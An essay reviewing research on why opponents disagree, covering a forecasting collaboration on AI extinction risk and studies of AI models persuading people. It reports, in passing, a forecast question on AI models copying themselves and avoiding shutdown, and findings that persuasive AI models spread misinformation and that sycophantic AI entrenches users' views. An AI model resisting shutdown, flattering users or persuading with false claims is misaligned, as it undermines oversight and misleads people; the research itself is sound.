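*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration about AI that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent.

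The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years.

Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

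| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but argument probably caused little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because they thought governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks before the project began. Only one of the six clearly cited evidence about the risk itself, saying that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less disastrous for other human species than the participant had thought. The researchers had also picked people with extreme views, so some movement towards the middle was likely even without a debate.

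One sceptic saw a 50 per cent chance of changing their estimate within seven years, and almost no chance that the change would be downwards. After noticing that Bayes' rule doesn't allow such a foreseeable shift, the sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten, which still left it far below one in a million.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups gave the same three for the sceptics' side, which were that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry rests on theory with few real examples. For the concerned side, both groups mentioned how fast AI was improving, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how competition tempts companies to take risks.

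This was easier than an ideological Turing test, because no judge had to guess who had written which summary and the researchers themselves decided that the lists matched. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" when they present it and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate.

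Still, a few people are enough to show that opponents can know each other's main arguments and go on disagreeing by a factor of more than a hundred. A sample of 22 volunteers can't show how often this happens elsewhere. The researchers chose people who were good at explaining themselves and willing to cooperate, so misunderstanding may play a much larger part in ordinary arguments.

The word "sceptic" can be misleading, because many of the sceptics didn't think AI was safe. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. People with those views could agree on what to do while disagreeing about how likely the danger was.

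### How much one answer would help

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one were about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

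They got this figure by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and taking the median pair. The people in that pair have the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

1. Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent.
2. Each estimated the risk of catastrophe if METR did find them. Yael said 30.5 per cent.
3. The researchers worked out the risk if METR didn't. Yael's overall estimate was 22.9 per cent, which has to be the average of her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, her other estimate must be 19.4.
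4. They measured how much Blake and Yael would disagree in each case. The measure multiplies the difference between two probabilities by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. It uses logarithms because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is often more important than a rise from 15 to 18.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
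| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

5. They needed one probability for the crux, so they combined Blake's and Yael's. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which is a probability of about 0.22.
6. The expected disagreement is then 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07. That is about 5 per cent less than 1.13.

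The expected gap between Blake and Yael falls by about one percentage point, from 22.7 to 21.7. If METR found the abilities, both would become more worried and the gap would grow. The gap is expected to shrink overall because METR is more likely to find nothing, in which case Yael would become a little less worried.

Yael shouldn't expect to relax on average, by her own estimates. She appears to relax in the calculation only because it uses a lower probability for the crux than she does. So the 5 per cent depends on a compromise between two forecasts that neither forecaster accepts.

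The figure is also low partly because of arithmetic. Somebody who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. A question can therefore be a crux in the informal sense and still score badly on this measure. If AI systems caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. But that sceptic saw only a 0.25 per cent chance of this happening, so the question does little to reduce the expected disagreement.

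The numbers are also too rough to read much into the difference between a crux that would remove 5 per cent of the disagreement and one that would remove 3 per cent. The METR question would remove 23 per cent of the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant, but it would increase the disagreement for a few pairs. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if both happened was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent.

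### Evidence that each side would read differently

Some answers would push the groups apart. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. But the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned participants would then become slightly more worried, so the expected result is a wider gap.

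By 2030, the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried, and the concerned group from whether those alignment researchers had become less worried. Both sides treated a change of mind as evidence when it came from people whose reasoning they already trusted. Henry and Richard have the same difficulty with each other.

Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. People within each group disagreed about this, so it can't explain the gap between the groups.

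### Theory and experience

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned thought it was that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi described the difference as two ways of calculating the risk. Sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply the probabilities. If there are five such steps, each with a 30 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.2 per cent. The concerned list what would have to go right. If survival takes five steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is about 41 per cent. Neither calculation contains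 a mistake, but sceptics start by assuming that things will turn out all right, while the concerned start by assuming that they won't.

The groups differed most over arguments with many steps. The concerned were willing to rely on a chain of reasoning about a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. The sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much, because the world usually turns out to be more complicated than the theory. They preferred to start from how often similar things had happened before, but the concerned replied that nothing similar had happened.

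The clearest sign of this difference is how the groups answered a question about whether, by 2030, theorists would find a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5 per cent chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1 per cent. This disagreement about what a solution would show is what we would expect if the groups' standards differ. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, so the sceptics may have distrusted the panel as much as the theory.

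This disagreement seems to come more from different standards of evidence than from misunderstanding. It isn't a deep disagreement in Lynch's sense, though, because both sides would accept a real demonstration. If METR found that AI models could copy themselves and resist being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned would worry less. Henry and Richard have no comparable test for the age of the Earth. But the concerned think a convincing demonstration of AI's dangers might come too late to be useful.

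### Agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The researchers defined six such outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI or by people using it.

| When at least one of the six happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
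|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned put it at 40 per cent. The groups also gave almost the same chance, 90 and 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought AI would take much longer to master physical tasks and the last few jobs that need people, and that society would adopt it slowly.

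Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when it would be. But part of the agreement comes from asking a wider question. Even before 2100, the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of less than five on the six outcomes together, compared with more than a hundred on existential catastrophe. Nobody has shown that people can forecast eighty years ahead, let alone a thousand, and most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance for the years 2200 to 3023 may mean little more than that a lot can happen in eight centuries.

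### What happened to the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three on tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

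Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For instance, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

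The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So neither side can yet say that its opponents are simply bad at forecasting. A concerned expert could object that accuracy in forecasting the price of hydrogen is a poor guide to someone's judgement about AI. The experts did better on the AI questions alone, but there were only four such questions, and they measured what AI could do rather than how dangerous it would be.

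For example, one possible crux from 2023 was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem from a list that included the Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023.

The sceptics had given this a 20 per cent chance and the concerned 10 per cent, so the group that worried less about AI expected more of it in this case. Participants also said how likely they would consider a catastrophe if this happened. The median estimates were 0.12 per cent among sceptics and 20 per cent among the concerned, the same as the two groups' estimates at the end of the project, so even an achievement on that scale would not narrow their disagreement.

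### Moving together without a debate

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the early results, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale they used, credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages for people who answered both times.

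| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had asked them to persuade each other. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster thinks AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, while the median expert thinks this will happen by 2030.

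Superforecasters and experts have also come closer on some risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent.

The surveys show two groups coming closer on how much AI will do, but the people in the 2023 study had never disagreed much about that. The superforecasters who had doubted that AI would progress quickly saw it happen, and most of them didn't need to change their standards to respond. Their response doesn't show that events resolved the disagreement that remained after four months of argument, because this panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, the institute didn't choose the experts for being worried about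 AI, and an event that kills 50 people is far from extinction.

### When scientists design the test together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for an alternative to the hostile replies that scientists often publish about each other's work. One of his own was about a question he had made famous. People who read that Linda is a bright former student activist often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought many of them had misunderstood the question, and that fewer would make the mistake if asked how many of a hundred women like Linda fitted each description. He and Kahneman ran a series of experiments with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2001 they reported that the results depended on the exact wording, but Kahneman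 and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

In a 2022 lecture, Kahneman said that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters to them. He had noticed that when people agreed to a test and the result went against them, they suddenly found flaws in the test that nobody had seen before.

Supporters of two theories of consciousness tried the method on a much larger scale, and *Nature* published the results in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a major part. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. The two sides agreed on their predictions before independent laboratories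 recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures.

Both theories failed an important test. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the researchers mostly didn't find one. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised as long as the person saw the picture, and they didn't. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters pointed to the predictions that had succeeded, and suggested that the electrodes might have missed the synchronised areas, or that people might have paid little attention to the picture disappearing.

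These replies could be right, since a prediction can fail because of an extra assumption rather than the theory itself. But the supporters could easily have raised such doubts before they saw the data. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiments hadn't tested its central claims. That dispute is about what counts as a test of a theory, so the two teams couldn't have settled it by agreeing on what to measure.

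Kahneman had more success with the question of whether money makes people happier. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once a household earned about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. He and Kahneman went through Killingsworth's data, again with Mellers, and published a joint answer in 2023. Among the least happy fifth of people, happiness levelled off at about $100,000, but it kept rising for everyone else.

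Kahneman and Killingsworth trusted the same data, and part of their dispute was about what the earlier survey had measured. Its questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish the happy from the very happy. Kahneman accepted that he and Deaton should have written about unhappiness, and Killingsworth accepted that his overall average had hidden an unhappy minority.

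## What conversation changes in ordinary people: beliefs or standards of evidence

Kahneman and Killingsworth trusted the same data, which made their dispute about happiness much easier to settle. People who argue about vaccines or gun laws often don't trust each other's data. They may have different standards of evidence, or they may share standards but disagree about which sources meet them. If they share standards, good evidence from a source they both trust should help, but if they don't, even a long conversation may not resolve the disagreement.

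### Different standards or different sources

One way to find out whether conversation changes people's standards of evidence is to ask them how they decide what to believe. The communication researchers Kelly Garrett and Brian Weeks asked Americans how far they trusted their gut feelings about facts, how much they wanted evidence, and whether they thought powerful people decide what counts as true. According to *How Epistemic Beliefs about Climate Change Predict Climate Change Conspiracy Beliefs*, people who relied on their gut or thought truth was political believed more conspiracy theories, and people who wanted evidence believed fewer. *Pandemic or “Plandemic”?* similarly reports that people who relied on their own judgement were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about Covid-19, while people who relied on authorities were less likely to.

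People describe their standards of evidence differently, but their descriptions don't always predict what they believe. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* reports no link between intuitive thinking and belief in climate conspiracy theories on either side. Their descriptions may also result from the dispute. A woman who has decided that health officials lie about vaccines will naturally say that she trusts her own judgement more than theirs, but she may still think that people should generally believe honest experts.

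Trust seems to be at least as important as how people reason. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* describes a survey of about 700 people, in which those who generally mistrusted what others told them were somewhat more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs (a correlation of 0.30) but did no worse than others on a test of analytical thinking. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which someone finds a claim less credible because newspapers, government and universities all endorse it, since their agreement looks coordinated. Bob treated the local reporter in much the same way when he thought she was wrong more often than right. He and Ann used the same rule and differed only in what they believed about the reporter.

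The best experiments on this question compare facts with personal experience. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) ran 15 studies in the United States for *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*. They first asked 251 people what would make them respect the opinion of someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. Most (56 per cent) said facts and statistics, and 21 per cent said personal experience.

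In one study, research assistants posed as passers-by in North Carolina and argued about guns with 153 people, always taking the opposite side. People treated the assistants as more rational when they described something that had happened to them than when they cited facts. In another study, 1,897 people read about a woman who disagreed with them about gun laws. They rated her rationality at 5.05 on average if she described a relevant experience, 4.66 if she gave facts and 3.84 if she gave no reason.

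Kubin and colleagues then varied whether the other person agreed with the participant, and whether the subject was moral, such as guns, or not, such as which blender to buy. Participants were most doubtful when an opponent offered facts about a moral question. When they disagreed about blenders, they respected an opponent who offered facts as much as one who offered personal experience.

The pattern was the same for liberals and conservatives, which is evidence against the idea that only one side respects facts. Both sides seem to have shared a standard but applied it much more strictly to a statistic when an opponent quoted it in an argument they cared about.

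Participants rated how much they doubted the statement itself, which doesn't show that they think one anecdote proves more than a survey. Few people would invent a story about their daughter being hit by a stray bullet, but anybody can pick a misleading statistic, so it may be reasonable to doubt the statistic more. A listener can also believe the story without supporting any particular gun law. Kubin and colleagues measured respect rather than persuasion, and they don't claim that the stories changed anyone's mind.

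### Two explanations of why argument fails

If opponents often share standards of evidence, something else must explain why they so seldom persuade each other. Many psychologists attribute it to *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning toward the conclusion one wants to reach. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of ordinary paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme. The strip couldn't change colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer for it to change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it was good news.

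Carl may do the same with statistics. He accepts a study about seat belts at once, but he checks a study about vaccines line by line until he finds a fault. In a strong form of this theory, giving him more evidence is useless because he will always find a fault in it.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a different explanation in 2011, the *argumentative theory of reasoning*. As Freeborn and colleagues summarise it, reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and defend their own views. If so, we should expect people to be one-sided when they produce arguments, but more careful when they judge somebody else's, because listeners need to avoid being misled.

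In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, and then to judge explanations that other people had supposedly given. One of these explanations was actually the participant's own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they rejected bad explanations more often than good ones.

Both theories predict that Carl will argue one-sidedly, but they make different predictions about how he will respond to a good argument from someone else. If he is protecting a belief he wants to keep, he should resist it. If he is one-sided only because he has been producing arguments rather than judging them, it should have some effect on him, as long as he doesn't think the speaker is trying to deceive him. He may have kept his belief for years only because nobody he knows could give him a good reply.

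### Talking to the other side

A conversation with an opponent should supply those replies, but most researchers who arrange such conversations have measured whether people come to like each other. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired American Democrats and Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, 478 people described their perfect day to each other. Only about half of the pairs knew they were talking to a supporter of the other party.

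Participants who knew their partner supported the other party felt 9 degrees warmer towards that party's voters afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Santoro and Broockman compare this to undoing two decades of growing dislike. Three months later the effect had disappeared. The conversations didn't change people's views on policy even at first, which isn't surprising because they were about topics like beaches and breakfast.

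In the second experiment, with 338 people, some pairs talked about why they supported their own party or disliked the other one. These conversations had no clear effect on warmth. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to. The pairs who criticised each other's parties may have moved slightly closer on policy, but the result was weak enough to be due to chance.

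Other researchers have had more success with political topics when they prepared people first. In 2019, political scientists had over 500 people in the Philadelphia area read an article about how much the two parties agree on, then talk face to face. Participants' hostility towards the other party fell by almost 20 per cent, according to The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations*. The article may explain part of the drop, since people often exaggerate how extreme their opponents are.

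*Deep canvassing* is meant to change opinions as well as feelings. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks for their view, and listens without criticising it. They then tell a story about someone the issue affects and ask whether the voter has been through anything similar. In a 2016 study of 501 voters in Miami, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later.

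Kalla and Broockman then ran three experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, to find out which part of the conversation mattered. When canvassers only gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, voters' attitudes didn't change. When they gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter, attitudes became more welcoming and stayed that way for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would move a voter from the 50th percentile of welcoming attitudes to about the 53rd.

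This result seems to support motivated reasoning as the explanation, because arguments failed until the canvasser had shown some sympathy. But the voters were deciding how to treat a group of people, which is partly a question of values. Hearing about an immigrant's life could reasonably affect that decision in a way that a statistic wouldn't. A story would be a less reasonable basis for changing one's mind about a factual question, such as the age of the Earth.

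*Deliberative polling*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people much more time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts from both sides. They then survey the participants again.

In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin and his colleagues compared them with a similar group who had stayed at home. The participants moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided the parties most, and they came to like the other party's supporters more. The share of Republican participants who wanted unauthorised immigrants to have to go home before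 applying to live in the country fell from 79 per cent to 40 per cent.

About a year later, the researchers found that participants differed from the comparison group in how they planned to vote and how they actually voted. They think this was because the weekend made participants more engaged in politics, so they kept following the news and thinking about the issues.

This is the best evidence that discussion can bring the views of ordinary opponents closer together. But we can't tell how much of the change came from talking to opponents and how much from the briefing papers or the experts, because everyone who attended had all three. The result also doesn't show that anyone changed their standards of evidence. A Republican who learned more about how immigration law works could change her mind about the policy while judging evidence as she had before.

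### Concessions on Change My View

People also argue without an organiser on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 of these posts and their replies. They used AI models to sort the replies by strategy, then calculated which strategies were associated with a delta. In their results, a positive number means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn one.

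| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 |
| Showing empathy | +0.39 |
| Using logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Directly challenging the poster's assumptions or arguments | −0.37 |
| Changing the subject | −0.48 |

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession shows the poster how much the two people already agree on, which makes the evidence that follows easier to accept. A direct challenge may instead draw attention to background beliefs they don't share.

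At least some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A reply that concedes most of what a poster says and objects to one detail can earn a delta if the poster revises that detail, which is a much smaller change than giving up the whole opinion. People may also be more generous to a poster who already sounds open to persuasion. The data are correlational, so they can't show that adding a concession makes an argument more persuasive.

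Unlike most people in an argument, the forum's users have also volunteered to have their minds changed. The outcomes were hard to predict. The researchers showed AI models half of a discussion and asked whether it would end in a delta. Even after the researchers corrected the forecasts, they were slightly worse than one based only on how often deltas occur.

### Taking the facts out

Human persuaders differ in warmth, knowledge and patience, so it is hard to isolate what makes one succeed. With an AI model as the persuader, researchers can change one feature of the conversation and keep the rest much the same. This makes AI models useful for studying how people form beliefs, whatever one thinks of using them to persuade.

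In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe one and give their reasons for believing it. An AI model then replied to those reasons with counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was about as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought such people hardly respond to evidence.

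People might have shifted their beliefs because they considered the AI neutral, because it was polite, or because its long answers wore them down. The same researchers tested these explanations with 1,290 new participants, whose average belief at the start was 82 on a scale from 0 to 100 (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*).

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
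|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat of the original dialogue) | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| People heard that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| People heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts from the AI's arguments, made a clear difference. The AI still said that the theory was false and was just as friendly, but it used stories and analogies and asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

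A second experiment, with 903 people, had a comparison group talk to the AI about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conspiracy dialogue and by 1.4 points in the comparison group. A single message that answered the person's own reasons, with no conversation, reduced belief by 11.8 points. Of those who began by thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23 per cent ended the full dialogue thinking it was more likely false.

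In Bayesian terms, someone who made the average change, from 80.5 to 65.9 per cent, would have gone from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. That person treated the AI's evidence as about twice as probable if the theory was false as if it was true. The change is in the right direction, but it is modest given how weak the case for most of these theories is.

These results are hard to reconcile with strong motivated reasoning. Belief fell by 8 points even among people who called the conspiracy theory very important to their worldview, and it also fell among people whose friends and family agreed with them. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found an effect on beliefs with long ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. Mercier and Sperber's theory fits these results better because it predicts that people will respond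 to good arguments once someone offers them.

In the experiment, an AI that couldn't use facts also stopped citing sources and gave fewer precise details, so the results can't show which of these matters. The tests would have missed small effects. The participants had signed up for online studies, which the most committed believers may not do.

### A harder case

Before the 2024 US presidential election, *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims that fraud had affected the 2020 election. The AI replied to each person's own claims. In some conversations it also tailored its arguments to the person's values, but this made no significant difference.

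The effects were much smaller than in the other experiments. After the fact-based dialogue, people's belief that fraud had changed the result fell by only 3 to 4 points out of 100. The strongest believers changed their views most, though they also had the most room to change. Some of the difference between the experiments may be because leading Republicans were still repeating this claim, while Costello's participants had mostly chosen theories that no party depends on.

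The facts may not have caused all of the change either. In the second experiment, some people talked to an AI that said the election wasn't stolen but gave no facts or reasons. In the preregistered sample, their belief that fraud had decided the election fell by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 points for people whose dialogue included facts. Only the dialogue with facts lowered people's confidence in the specific claims they had described themselves, by 3.1 points.

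Hopkins and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment whether votes would be counted fairly in 2024. People who had just become less sure about fraud in 2020 were no more confident about the coming election. They seem to have dropped some evidence for a belief about the 2020 election without changing how much they trusted the people who run elections.

### Facts that aren't true

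If facts persuade people, do true ones persuade them more? *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

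The AI models shifted opinion more than any of the human persuaders did. In the first experiment, the models shifted it by about 13 points out of 100 and the elite debaters by about 8. The models could write far more in the same time, averaging 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

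Across both human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, while the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Earlier studies had similar findings. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported in 2025 that the AI models that gave the most information were the most persuasive, and also gave the most misinformation. Rand, who also worked on that research, told the magazine, "It’s not like lies are more compelling than truth."

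So people change their minds in response to specific information that bears on the question, or statements that look like it. This makes the results on conspiracy theories less reassuring. The believers in that experiment changed their minds for reasons that seemed good and mostly were, but many of them might also have been persuaded by equally detailed false claims. A standard such as "believe what the evidence supports" doesn't protect people from false claims if they can't check the evidence.

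Most of the effect on policy opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The drop in conspiracy beliefs had lasted for two months, but that doesn't show it would last for ten.

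### Why people argue less with a machine

People may also accept more from an AI because they don't bother to argue with it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and Jung ran on disagreements such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All participants talked to an AI, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI changed their minds more. They also argued less, using "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own view.

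Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no point in trying with a machine. People argued more when he and Jung told them the AI could be persuaded, and the AI lost much of its advantage over a supposed human. It also lost that advantage when people received a message they couldn't reply to.

This fits what Mercier and Sperber say about producing arguments. If Carl has to answer Ruth, he searches his memory for reasons to distrust vaccines, finds some, and ends up more convinced. If he only listens, he judges her reasons instead. People in a real argument spend much of their time answering each other, so the conversation may strengthen both their views even when each has good points.

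But the effect doesn't seem to be essential for changing belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues found that calling the conversation a debate didn't make it less persuasive. They also cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and others in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew it was an AI. Perhaps it is much harder to answer a detailed point about the melting of steel than to think of another reason to exercise in the morning.

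*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions on social issues stayed close to where they had started, even after repeated arguments from AI models. The people whose views did shift tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and outgoing, and to enjoy thinking hard. Both the models and the humans used fallacious reasoning in about one in six remarks, which may be one reason the models were less persuasive than a model answering a person's own claims with evidence.

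A conversation can also make people surer that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed conflicts from their own lives with an AI that tended to agree with them. They became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace.

Outside an experiment, people choose whom to talk to. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is difficult to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. Researchers pay participants to listen to arguments against their own views, which few people seek out in their free time.

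### Whether anyone's standards changed

Many people in Costello's experiments changed their beliefs, mainly when the AI gave them evidence, even though they were thought to be beyond persuasion. If their standards gave official evidence no weight, more of it shouldn't have changed their beliefs. So many of them probably shared the relevant standards already and had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. This doesn't follow for the people whose beliefs didn't change, some of whom may have had different standards.

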